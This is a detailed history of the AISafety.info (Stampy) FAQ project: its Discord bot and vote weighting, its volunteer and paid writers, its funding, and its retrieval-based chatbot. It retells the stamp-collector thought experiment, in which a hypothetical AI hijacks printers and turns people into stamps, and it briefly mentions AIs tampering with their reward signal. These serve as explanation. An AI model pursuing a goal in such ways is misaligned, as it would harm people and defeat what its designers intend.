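# Stampy's AI Safety Info (aisafety.info): a volunteer-built FAQ on existential risk from AI

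## From a Discord bot to a public FAQ, 2020 to 2022

AISafety.info is a website of short answers to questions about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started it, and volunteers and paid editors write and maintain it. Its central topic is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Much of the writing on alignment is long and meant for readers who already know the field, so a large part of the site's work is distillation, which means rewriting research or long arguments as short, clear explanations with links to the originals.

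According to a draft note on its scope, AISafety.info deals mainly with future systems that can outsmart people, and with AI acting in ways its designers and users did not intend. The site mostly leaves out cases where an AI faithfully carries out a harmful order. Its stated aim is to inform readers about the risk without campaigning for any particular policy.

### The Discord bot

In *AI Safety and Solutions*, a Clearer Thinking podcast interview released in May 2021, Miles said that many people who enjoyed his YouTube videos would probably be interested in doing more, but no opportunity came up and they went on with their lives. YouTube's comment section didn't help much, because it handles threads badly and loses track of conversations. So Miles opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, where viewers could talk to each other. At the time of the recording, only people who funded his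 videos through the site Patreon could join, and about a hundred had.

The server also had a bot, whose code repository dates from September 2020. Viewers asked more questions under Miles's videos than he had time to answer well. The bot scanned the comments for questions and posted one in a Discord channel every few hours. Members with varying levels of expertise discussed it, agreed on an answer and had the bot post it as a reply on YouTube.

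Miles named the bot Stampy after a stamp-collecting machine in one of his older videos for the YouTube channel Computerphile. In that thought experiment, a collector builds a machine with an internet connection and a very accurate model of the world. The machine predicts how many stamps it would get from each sequence of messages it could send over the next year, then sends the sequence that would bring in the most. Hijacking the world's printers would produce more stamps than buying them at auction, and turning every available source of carbon, including people, into stamps would produce even more. Nothing in the machine's goal counts against that last plan, because the goal includes only stamps.

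### The stamp vote

The bot's replies went out under Miles's videos "in a sort of semi-official way", as he put it to Clearer Thinking, and he wanted some assurance of quality before they did. The procedure ran like this:

1. A member writes a reply and asks the bot to post it.
2. Other members who think the reply is good enough add a stamp, a small reaction icon, to the message.
3. The bot adds up the stamps, counting each one according to the score of the person who placed it.
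4. When the total reaches a threshold, the bot posts the reply on YouTube.

The scores in step 3 also come from stamps. A member's score depends on how many stamps other people have put on that member's replies, and stamps from people with high scores count for more. Someone who writes answers that the group trusts therefore gains more say over which other answers go out. Miles agreed with his interviewer's comparison to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more when it comes from a page that attracts valuable links.

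The scores depended on one another, so they formed a set of simultaneous linear equations. The bot put all the votes into a matrix and used NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to solve for everyone's score at once. Miles fixed his own score at one.

He described the rule in words. A simple set of equations that fits the description, using PageRank's convention that a voter's weight splits across all the votes they have cast, is

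$$s_{\text{Miles}} = 1, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \frac{v_{ji}}{V_j}\, s_j \quad \text{for everyone else.}$$

Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s score, $v_{ji}$ is the number of stamps that person $j$ has put on $i$'s replies, and $V_j$ is the number of stamps $j$ has given in total. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a server with three members:

| Stamps given by | on Miles's replies | on Ana's replies | on Ben's replies |
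| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles | – | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 4 | – | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | – |

Ana receives four fifths of Miles's weight and half of Ben's, so her score is $a = 0.8 + 0.5b$. Ben receives a fifth of Miles's weight and a fifth of Ana's, so his score is $b = 0.2 + 0.2a$. The solution is $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.4$. If the threshold were 1.2, no single stamp would be enough to send a reply. Stamps from Ana and Ben together would total 1.4, which is enough, and stamps from three people with Ben's score would just reach the threshold. A newcomer whose replies have never earned a stamp has a score of zero, so a hundred such newcomers stamping the same reply would add nothing to its total.

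Miles said he wasn't sure he strictly needed to fix his own score. In this example, the fixed value only sets the scale, because the stamps on his replies would give him $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.0$ anyway. But if two accounts stamp only each other, their equations are $x = y$ and $y = x$, which any number satisfies. PageRank avoids this by passing on only part of each vote's weight. With a similar discount, the two accounts' scores would fall to zero, and everyone else's scores would derive from Miles's fixed score. Miles said he wanted the scores to reflect his idea of a good response because it was his channel, and the discount would bring them closer to that.

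### The wiki, the FAQ and their names

A reply under a YouTube video helps the person who asked and perhaps a few others, but the same questions come up again under the next video. Miles's volunteers began to keep questions and answers in a wiki that anyone could improve, then used it to build a public, interactive FAQ meant as a single point of entry to the subject. A search box running in the visitor's browser matched questions by meaning as well as by exact wording. The page's address recorded which questions a visitor had open, so visitors could share links to an exact position in the FAQ. The developers hoped to use these links for ready-made paths, such as one for people who wanted the basics and one for people who doubted there was a problem.

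An early trial of the wiki took place in Norway. Four students from the effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wrote and organised answers for three hours a week over six weeks, about 72 hours in total. All four were very new to AI. They reported that writing for a real audience held their attention better and made them put more into learning. The developers added features after watching how the students used the software. These self-reports from four volunteers are thin evidence about learning, and they don't show whether beginners write accurate answers. An FAQ open to beginners has to check accuracy through review.

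AISafety.info first appeared at stampy.ai under the Discord bot's name, so for a while "Stampy" meant both the bot and the FAQ. After feedback suggesting that the name would put off serious people, the developers built an alternate version at Alignment.Wiki, with the same content and a more professional design. When they announced it, they already expected to move again, to aisafety.info, and asked readers what they thought.

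The playful version continued after the move. In March 2023 *Stampy's AI Safety Info new distillations 1* (2023), an update from the project's first group of paid writers, called Stampy the site's "more playful clone". A month later the project's slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), listed stampy.ai and aisafety.info as addresses of the same FAQ, with the Discord bot as a separate item. A later announcement combined the two names in its title, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. "Stampy" has since become the name of the site's chatbot, as in AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*

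### The question threads

The team took questions from YouTube comments and, starting in late 2022, from a series of forum threads inviting all questions about AGI safety, "especially basic ones". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can act across a very wide range of problems, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The threads ran on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The team planned roughly one thread a month, and *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* (2023) shows that the series was still running in July 2023.

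The rules were meant to make people less hesitant to ask questions. Readers needed no background knowledge and did not have to search for an answer first. They could even ask about things they already knew, to hear how someone else would explain them. The organisers asked everyone to think very carefully before downvoting a question. Anyone who posted in the thread agreed that AISafety.info could reuse the text, so the organisers encouraged people to answer a little more broadly than the question required, to help others with similar questions. If the FAQ already had an answer, the preferred reply was a link to it, and improving that answer was better still.

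The organisers also used the threads to recruit. They said the FAQ was not yet ready for readers to send to all their friends, but it was ready for a batch of new editors.

One reader asked why alignment researchers talk only about human values and ignore the interests of other animals, given that advanced AI would transform their lives too. The first answer was that most of the technical difficulty lies in getting an AI to hold any chosen values reliably, and that "human values" is mainly a convenient phrase for talking to other humans. The questioner objected that people and animals want incompatible things, and that solving the problem for one individual might leave most of the work undone. Someone else brought up Harsanyi's theorem, a result in welfare economics that derives a way of combining individual preferences from assumptions about rationality. The questioner replied that real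 people don't meet those assumptions, and that groups would have no reason to accept the combined result.

Miles joined in, arguing that a single person is already a barely coherent mix of conflicting wants, and that an AI would have to resolve those conflicts to serve that person well. Going from one person to many is then a change of degree. He acknowledged a weaker kind of alignment, in which the AI doesn't kill its user and follows commands more or less as intended. Scaled up, that would only produce an AI that doesn't wipe out humanity and obeys some subset of it. He called this outcome dramatically suboptimal but said he would take it at this point.

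The questioner guessed that Miles considered aligning an AI with one human more than half of the whole problem. The questioner's own estimate was under 20%, because a great many people would gladly use AI to harm others, and an AI aligned with such a person endangers everybody else. Another participant conceded that making an AI do what its designer wants does basically nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. The disagreement concerned the scope of AISafety.info, which mostly excludes harm from obedient AI. Nobody in the exchange showed that this scope was wrong, but the questioner had a fair point that solving the problem within it could still leave the world in serious trouble.

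Specialists also responded to the invitation to ask basic questions. One LessWrong reader asked *Why do people keep saying we should maximize log(odds) instead of odds?*, a question about how to value small improvements in humanity's chance of survival. Others asked for the best critique of a particular research paper, or the reason for a change in a course syllabus. The editors also learned from such questions where the FAQ lacked material. When a reader asked two questions, Coutu replied that the FAQ had nothing yet on the first and suggested a related answer on prosaic alignment, the hope of aligning AI without fundamentally new ideas.

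### plex and Alignment Ecosystem Development

Miles was the project's public face, but he has said that perfectionism makes him slow, and it was an organiser known as plex who kept the volunteers coming and working. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding page from 2023, credits plex with more than ten years of community management and with being "the glue holding the project together" for two and a half years. That means plex arrived around the start of 2021, within months of the bot's first code. The Norwegian students thanked plex for help with their project, and anyone who wanted to run a similar one could write to plex for an invitation to Miles's server and an introductory call.

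Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group around plex, applied the same approach to the whole field. It builds shared AI safety websites and recruits volunteers for them. By early 2023 it was active and had its own Discord server. It lists among its projects a map of AI safety organisations and separate directories of training programmes and of local and online communities. Many newcomers need these resources, and no single research group has much reason to maintain them.

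Its volunteers also took the idea behind the stamps further. *EigenKarma*, a post from early 2023, describes a voting system in which trust again passes from person to person but does not start from one person like Miles. Each user's upvotes determine whom that user trusts, so an author can have a high score for one reader and none for another. A commenter objected that newcomers, whom nobody trusts yet, would never have their writing seen. This was less of a problem with the stamp vote because, although a newcomer's stamp counted for nothing, everyone in the channel could read the newcomer's answer, and one or two trusted members could send it out.

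Alignment Ecosystem Development's most useful project for the FAQ was probably its website, alignment.dev, a project board that connects volunteers with AI safety projects that need them. The group calls AISafety.info, led by Miles, a "close partner project". Programmers and writers who came to the board without a project in mind could find the FAQ there and follow it to Miles's Discord server, where the editors worked.

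## How answers are written, and the paid fellowships of 2023

In early 2023 the project began paying some of its editors. The team opened its announcement, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, by explaining why the FAQ was needed. They said that newcomers to AI safety want different things and that sending each to the right article or group takes knowledge that is hard to find, so they wanted a single link that would suit almost anyone.

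The team argued that the usual FAQ is a poor fit for that job because readers have trouble finding their question in a long one, and a short one doesn't answer it. AISafety.info shows only some example questions at first, and opening one adds related questions to the page. Visitors can also search for a specific question and, if the site has no answer yet, ask the editors to write one.

This design lets a site hold hundreds of answers without showing them all at once, but people still have to write them. The team admitted that the FAQ was not yet comprehensive. When a commenter asked whether two earlier contests for AI safety arguments had inspired the fellowship, the team said they had not. As far as it knew, those contests had no clear outlet for their entries, whereas the project had spent three years building one. Miles could send large numbers of people there once the content was good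 enough.

### One answer, from request to correction

Every answer on the site comes from a Google Doc, and most of the editing happens there and on Miles's Discord server. One example is the answer to "What are polysemantic neurons?", which the paid writers listed among their work for May 2023 in AISafety.info's *New Distillations #3* (2023). A neuron in a neural network is a small unit that outputs a number. It is polysemantic if several unrelated things in the input can each make that number large.

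An answer may begin with a reader's request. In AISafety.info's *New Distillations #1* (2023), the writers invited people to request anything, basic or advanced, and promised that a writer would start work on it. Writers could also pick from the team's list of questions on Coda, an online document service, which gave each one a status such as "Not started" or "Bulletpoint sketch".

The writer then drafts a few paragraphs in the question's Google Doc, with links to longer treatments elsewhere. Anyone can suggest changes to any doc. Writers can ask for direct edit access to the docs they're working on, and can eventually earn it for the whole collection. To discuss the draft, the writer opens a Discord thread and tags @feedback, a group any volunteer can join. After plenty of feedback, a writer who is confident in the text tags @reviewer, and the answer goes into on-site review, the last step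 before publication.

For an event in June 2023, the AISafety.info team also let writers start from a draft by a large language model. Writers had to mark the draft with a comment and take responsibility for anything the model had made up. The team told them not to try this on subjects they didn't know well enough to spot such errors.

The procedure the team described did not require a specialist to read the draft. That hardly matters for an answer like "What is compute?", which any careful reader can check, but an answer about polysemantic neurons is harder to check.

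The original answer, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, used the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether it was picking up some quality that cats and cars share, researchers had generated varied images that activate the neuron strongly. They got separate cat-like and car-like images instead of a blend. The answer attributed the neuron's behavior to "superposition", which it explained in a few lines as packing more features into a limited number of neurons.

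In a comment on the May post, a reader said they always confused superposition with polysemanticity and wished the answer would clarify the difference. A distiller replied that the writers kept each answer to the essentials because their readers' backgrounds varied so much, and admitted not really knowing whether there was a major difference. The distiller noted the comment, asked for sources and suggested that the reader could edit the docs directly. The distiller was honest, but the reply also shows that the team had published a technical answer while at least one of its writers was unsure about its main concept.

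The short explanation was still on the site in October 2024. A later rewrite, AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?*, explains that in superposition a network spreads its features over a smaller number of neurons, mixing them differently in each. On this account, superposition is a way the whole network stores features, and polysemantic neurons are what researchers find when they examine its neurons one at a time.

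The rewrite also estimates how much room this saves. With one feature per neuron, $n$ neurons carry $n$ features. Letting the features overlap a little raises the number to roughly $e^{Cn}$, where $C$ depends on how much overlap is acceptable. With an invented value of $C = 0.05$, 200 neurons could hold about 22,000 features. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent or nearly absent from most inputs. According to a footnote, real networks may not reach this limit when they also have to compute with the features.

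The reader who asked about superposition would learn much more from this version. But it is more than twice as long, covers research from 2023 and 2024, and would probably be too hard for some newcomers who could follow the original. The reader's comment may have had nothing to do with the rewrite, since neither version mentions it.

Readers can suggest corrections without joining the Discord server. An edit button in the corner of each answer opens its Google Doc, where anyone can comment or propose new wording. In April 2026 the project was still looking for volunteers to do this, according to *Volunteer projects*, a list on the website AISafety.com.

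### The fellowships

The first distillation fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, or a little over $14 an hour for a forty-hour week. Applicants worked on the site as volunteers until 6 March 2023, then sent in a form listing their contributions. The team looked at the quality of their questions and answers and at the feedback they gave other writers, which it measured partly through the stamp vote. It also gave credit for other help, such as organising co-working sessions or improving the editors' guidelines.

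This let the team choose people by how well they did the work itself, which is probably better evidence than a CV. It also favoured people who could afford weeks of unpaid work, though the team offered to take it into account if someone had less time.

The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023. AISafety.info announced at least five places for remote contractors at the same pay, and said part-time fellowships would probably be possible. Steven Kaas led the fellows.

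The fellows published samples of their work in the monthly "New Distillations" posts. The March post listed 23 answers, and the May post listed 20, plus a set of answers on how to help with AI safety. Some answers defined terms, such as "corrigibility" or "mutual information". Others responded to objections, such as "Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?", or summarised an organisation's plans. A reader of April's post, *New Distillations #2*, found the page on outer alignment (the problem of giving an AI an objective that captures what its designers want) too abstract and asked for examples simple enough for a five-year-old.

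A full cohort of five cost

$$5 \times 3 \times \$2{,}500 = \$37{,}500.$$

According to its funding application on Manifund, a site where donors pick charitable projects to fund, AISafety.info had funded the fellowships with grants of about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risks. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens had approached the project and paid for the first fellowship, so the Long-Term Future Fund presumably paid for the second.

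The first grant exceeded the stipends for five people by about $8,500, and the second by about $16,500. The second was enough for seven full places, and the team had said it might take more than five fellows. The application describes a group of five to ten people working remotely. Some of the money may have gone to prizes or to running the programme, but the team did not break down its spending.

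### The write-a-thons

The team chose the second group of fellows mainly through a write-a-thon on 16 to 18 June 2023, which it organised with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. Participants picked a question, registered as its main author and had the final say over the text during the event, though others could comment and suggest changes. Anyone busy that weekend could write on three consecutive days beforehand instead.

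The four best participants were to receive $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry drawn at random would get $200. The application form asked authors to rank the people who had helped most with their articles, and fellowship applicants also ranked the people they most wanted to work with. People who had helped others could apply without submitting an article. These rules gave participants a reason to edit each other's drafts, which they might otherwise have neglected in a contest for the best article.

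The team mostly did not try to get articles through review during a write-a-thon, so these events produced more drafts than published articles.

A second write-a-thon ran from 25 to 28 August. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)*, Siao (2023) described it as "legitimate peripheral participation", a term from learning research for small but real contributions by newcomers. Participants needed little technical knowledge, because some of the questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety.

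The third event ran from 6 to 9 October. This time the $200 went to the person judged most helpful to others rather than to a random entrant. In the announcement, AISafety.info (2023) said that participation in these events was the basis for applying to future fellowships.

### The soft launch

On 5 October 2023, the day before the third write-a-thon, the team asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to look for faults in the site. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site then had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Some of the live answers were older than the fellowships, so the total is not a count of what the fellows wrote.

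The team listed the feedback it wanted, roughly in order of priority. Factual or logical mistakes were first, especially subtle ones, followed by missing information, passages that were hard to understand, ways to make the text more engaging, oversights, and questions to add. The team also offered calls with specialists who would advise on their fields. It planned a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel once the answers were good enough.

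In its Manifund application, the team had already considered what might go wrong. The quality might never be high enough for a full launch. The site might also succeed in spreading views common in the AI safety community that turn out to be mistaken or lead people to bad decisions. Readers might become convinced that AI will be powerful without also learning that alignment is hard, in which case a popular site could do harm even if every sentence on it were accurate.

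The first commenter found the introduction unclear almost from the start. It said AI systems had grown "increasingly capable", and the commenter asked what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were. The introduction then moved on to superhuman skill and human extinction without explaining how an AI would get that far. The team agreed that this section needed a bit more text and more links, and added that a site for all audiences has to choose between leaving gaps in an argument and making an overview too long.

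The same commenter disliked the glossary, which the developers had introduced in May. It put a dotted underline and a pop-up definition on every occurrence of a term, so a paragraph that repeated "AGI" was full of underlines. The commenter wanted a definition only at the first occurrence. The team called this reasonable and promised to pass it on, but worried that readers might see an unmarked term and not realise it had been defined earlier.

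Another reader found the expanding questions confusing. Closing a question did not close the ones opened beneath it, so the page filled up and the reader couldn't tell which question had led to which. Some of the new questions also seemed random. The team agreed this was confusing and said it already planned to change how closing worked. It suspected that the random questions came from a "show more questions" option or were left over from something opened earlier, and asked for an example in case there was a bug. The complaint challenged a central argument of the fellowship announcement, that expanding questions would make a large FAQ easy to use.

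A smaller suggestion was to scroll the page after a click so that the full answer was visible. The person who replied said this hadn't bothered them at all until somebody mentioned it, but now it was the worst thing in the interface.

The team most wanted to hear about factual or logical errors, but none of the nine comments on the LessWrong post pointed one out. This is weak evidence that the 280 answers were correct, because the comments were few and mostly about presentation and funding, and readers may have put corrections in the Google Docs instead.

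### The number of visitors

In mid-2023 the team counted about 20,000 unique visitors a month across all the site's addresses. That autumn, under the Manifund application, Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors over the previous 30 days, excluding visitors from the soft launch. Kaas did not specify which addresses this covered, so traffic may not have fallen. He also thought the number was little guide to the longer term, because the team had been working on the content and front page and had done little to promote the site.

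A count of unique visitors is roughly the number of different browsers that loaded a site in a given period. Someone who left after five seconds counts as much as someone who read for an hour, and a person with a phone and a laptop may count twice. The figures can't show whether anyone understood an answer or remembered it a week later. To learn that, the team would have had to test readers and, ideally, compare them with people who had read something else.

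Rachel Weinberg, who commented on the application, had also asked how long visitors stayed, what kinds of people they were and how the site helped them. Kaas replied with the visitor count and the team's plans for promotion, but gave no data on these points. When someone else asked how many visitors later got involved in AI safety, the team again gave only the site's traffic.

### The third fellowship

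At the soft launch the team said it would announce a third fellowship soon. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that aimed to decide on applications quickly, had offered the team $75,000 for one, enough for ten places at the 2023 rate. The offer was a speculation grant, which lets an applicant receive money before the full round of decisions is over. To start sooner, Lightspeed Grants had borrowed the people who make such grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors.

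The project seems to have received the $75,000. In its results for the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $99,000 from Lightspeed for "Stampy's AI Safety Info", with $75,000 in the first instalment and $24,000 in the second. A separate row listed $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", all in the second instalment. The project had also made a larger application to Lightspeed to fund its developers, which Lightspeed had not accepted when the team wrote its Manifund page. The $97,000 may have been a later, smaller award for that work, but this is a guess, because the table lists no purpose for either grant.

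There is no public sign that a third fellowship ran. On the project's donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, the team first asked for money to "continue running distillation fellowships", but did not include them in its plans in a later appeal on the same page. People who entered the October write-a-thon hoping to qualify for a fellowship apparently never got the chance to apply for one.

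## The chatbot and its library of alignment texts, 2023 to 2026

Some readers ask questions that hardly anyone else will. Drafting an answer to each, getting feedback and reviewing it would take the editors a lot of time and help very few people. In its Manifund application, AISafety.info called these questions the "long tail" and said it was building an "automated distiller" for them, a chatbot that would search the alignment literature and summarise what it found. A chatbot can also adapt an explanation to the person asking. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, the post launching the prototype, the team said it hoped to serve both newcomers and researchers who wanted to learn a specific topic quickly.

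### The dataset, the bounty and the prototypes

The chatbot searches the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of papers, posts and transcripts that predates it. A group at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety research projects, compiled the dataset to map the field. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues wrote that the field was hard for young researchers to enter because researchers shared ideas quickly and in many media.

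The group started from a bibliography from early 2020 and added articles by hand, taking care to keep unrelated work out. The number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, was growing fast, but the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv seemed to be declining. The group suspected that it had missed recent papers. As it explained in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, it trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cite, ran it on arXiv's whole AI category and added everything that scored above 75%. With these additions, the collection showed a rapid increase in arXiv papers instead of a decline. The group hoped that someone would use the collection for a search service that matched texts by meaning.

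The incentive to build a chatbot was a $5,000 bounty from a LessWrong user called ArthurB, who wanted a conversational agent that could discuss bad arguments about alignment and guide newcomers past common misunderstandings. By 13 April 2023 the developers had five prototypes to compare, including the FAQ team's own, which they listed in *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*.

Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, built another of the five, AlignmentSearch. It looked up passages in the Alignment Research Dataset and had ChatGPT answer from them. The students attached the author and title to every passage, so that a search for Paul Christiano's view of interpretability could return text he had written even if it didn't contain his name. They left out LessWrong posts with negative scores to reduce the chance of the chatbot "parroting back foolishness".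 To follow a conversation, the program kept the user's last four questions and ChatGPT's latest answer.

From using the chatbot, the students judged it a massive improvement over plain ChatGPT, and its answers at least as good as those of the stronger GPT-4, but they gave no scores. One early user found that it had trouble with basic AI safety questions, and the students agreed that this sometimes happened.

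The developer of the FAQ team's prototype had only a couple of days to build it, but had already written a program that searched the dataset and extracted answers. Each answer was a few words copied from a passage. In *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023), the developer called these answers slow to produce and always unsatisfying. In March 2023 OpenAI gave programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT, which could write a full reply instead. The developers then combined the best features of the prototypes, including detailed citations, suggested follow-up questions and a step that rewrites a follow-up question so that it makes sense on its own. The rewriting matters for search because a question like "Why is that?" contains almost nothing to search for.

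### From a question to a cited answer

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages looked up in a document collection. A model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but with retrieval it can use a new paper once developers add it to the collection, without being retrained.

Before anyone asks a question, a program downloads the texts and splits them into passages of fixed size, which in AlignmentSearch were about 220 tokens, or roughly 160 words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The chatbot's index holds vectors of 1,536 numbers each. At launch the team used an OpenAI model, but the instructions in the code repository, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, now specify one from Voyage AI.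 Vectors from different models are not comparable, so changing models means converting every passage again. Converting 1.2 gigabytes of text cost the McGill students about $50.

When a visitor types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$. The usual measure of how well it matches a passage vector $p$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

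A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

In June 2024 a visitor asked the chatbot why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. Suppose that the collection held only three passages and that vectors had two numbers instead of 1,536. With the invented vector $q = (3, 4)$ for the question, and invented vectors for the passages, the scores are:

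| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: why an AI would protect its present goal | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| B: AI systems that tamper with their own reward signal | (0, 2) | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.80 |
| C: choosing an objective function for a chess program | (5, 0) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |

If the program keeps the best two, it puts A and B into the prompt with the question and citation instructions. The language model might then write that an AI judging the change by its present objective would see it as a failure (citing A), but that a system trained to seek reward might interfere with the reward signal (citing B). Passage C never reaches the model, even though it contains the words "objective function".

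StampyAI, the project's name on code-sharing sites, tells developers to set up the index with the dot product, the top of the fraction, instead of the full cosine. In the example, this would rank C (15) ahead of B (8) only because C's vector is longer. The two measures give the same ranking if every vector has length one, as vectors from embedding models commonly do.

The score measures how closely a passage matches the question in meaning, not whether the passage is true, so a confidently stated mistake about goal preservation could rank as high as A. Answer quality therefore depends heavily on which texts are in the collection.

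At launch, visitors could choose among three difficulty levels. The chatbot used the same passages for all three and changed only the instructions to the model. It also added human-written pop-up definitions of jargon and ended each generated answer with suggested questions from the FAQ. A darker background marked the human-written answers to those questions.

### What is in the dataset

The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives its size as 14,271 documents and about 472 megabytes. The page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists research papers, forum posts, course readings, YouTube transcripts and whole blogs, from DeepMind's safety researchers to the essayist Gwern Branwen. The file list in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* shows how much each source contributed as of August 2024, when the files came to about 440 megabytes:

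| Source | Megabytes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv papers | 117 | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80 | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56 | 13% |
| Blogs | 56 | 13% |
| EA Forum | 29 | 7% |
| YouTube | 21 | 5% |
| Everything else | 11 | 2% |

AISafety.info's own answers are part of "everything else" and take up less than one megabyte. An ordinary search also covers several hundred times as much other text, and the McGill students had planned to give the site's answers extra weight for their quality.

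The three forums supply well over a third of the text. The maintainers warn anyone training a model on the dataset that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The chatbot searches the same dataset, so someone who asks it how likely a catastrophe is will mostly get passages by people who worry about one, even when the citations are accurate.

A program updates the collection by going through each source and saving only new or changed articles in a database. A separate command converts these into vectors for the chatbot's index. Volunteers keep the individually chosen documents in a spreadsheet, and anyone can suggest additions. The maintainers can remove forum posts that lack the required topic tags.

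The team said at launch that automatic updates would supply the chatbot with newer information. But in August 2024 the newest files in the public copy of the dataset were nine months old, and the document count on its page is probably at least as old. Those files don't show how current the chatbot is, because it searches a separate index. A later reader of *AI Safety Chatbot* complained that the dataset had not been updated and that the chatbot had no information on some of the sites on a map of AI safety organisations. The missing sites are somewhat better evidence that the chatbot was out of date, although a collection of articles might never have included them.

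### How people used it, and what went wrong

The prototype ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. In spring 2024 a team member said the chatbot would probably switch to Anthropic's Claude 3, and by that summer it was running on Claude.

The chatbot's main fault is that it sometimes makes things up, even with a better model. The team has acknowledged this since launch, and AISafety.info advises readers to check the cited sources when in doubt. A citation shows which passage the model was given, but the model can still misread it or add a claim that isn't there. Newcomers are the least likely to notice such errors, and checking often means reading the long technical texts that the site was meant to spare them.

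To collect bad answers, the team published a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, that asked people to paste in their question, the generated answer and its citations. The team also logged everything, so one reader of the launch post expected people to report problems to the chatbot itself, but the team had no way to pick out messages meant as feedback. It planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and use the votes to compare prompts.

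*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* is the most detailed public evidence on the chatbot's performance. It contains notes by a team member who watched every screen recording involving the chatbot from early June to the beginning of August 2024. Much of the early use came from developers. Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" when the program had provided none. The reviewer traced this, and nearly all the other strange output, to a single bug that wrongly included the newest question in the program's summary of the conversation so far.

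Among the smaller faults, a question about whether AI would kill everyone produced an error message. When asked which model it used, the chatbot correctly named Claude, but then made up a further question about the risks of chatbots and added references. It often told visitors that Anthropic had built it, but when one asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, it said it did not know. A visitor who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" got a generated answer even though editors had written one, and the reviewer suggested matching typed questions to the FAQ by meaning. According to AISafety.info's description, the chatbot shows a human-written answer when one exists and generates one only when there is no match.

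In the recordings, many visits lasted only moments. Some people picked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, and fewer went on to another, which was almost always a suggested one too. In two months, only a few outsiders typed in sincere questions of their own, the kind the chatbot was built to answer. One was a game programmer considering a move into AI safety, and another wanted to know whether anyone had considered maximising "non-zero sum-ness" as an alignment principle. The second person had to rephrase the question a few times to get a relevant reply. The reviewer found all the answers to these sincere questions satisfactory.

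Specialists had less to gain from the chatbot. Retrieval can find them an obscure post, but experts who already know the literature need help with problems that no passage in it solves. A forum user argued that language models are of little use to alignment experts because their training data contains so little of the field, and that retrieval partly solves this. A team member replied that the chatbot would at first mainly be a way into existing knowledge, and offered researchers a test version in which they could choose the model and write their own instructions.

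### Curiosity, persuasion and the version for MIRI

In 2025 the developer of another chatbot about AI risk asked LessWrong readers to try it. One said the site seemed to try so hard to convince visitors that it made them wary, and that it would do better to ask about their beliefs first. A member of the AISafety.info team replied that it is hard to get a language model to do this. A model pushed to take an interest in what someone thinks tends to agree with whatever they believe, while one pushed the other way keeps arguing for some view already in the conversation. The member wrote that the team had improved its own chatbot a lot but still hadn't managed to make it curious about its users.

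This matters for an FAQ because people doubt the risk for different reasons. Someone who thinks engineers could always switch an AI off needs a different answer from someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away. A chatbot that doesn't identify the reader's objection may give a good explanation that doesn't address it.

The other developer said that the AISafety.info chatbot returned human-written answers well but handled very unusual questions poorly, and that its team cared more about linking to sources than about persuading people. The team member thought the chatbot had improved a great deal on unusual questions, especially in a test version, but admitted that its answers were too dense for the average person. Neither gave numbers, and the developer was judging a competitor while the team member was judging their own work.

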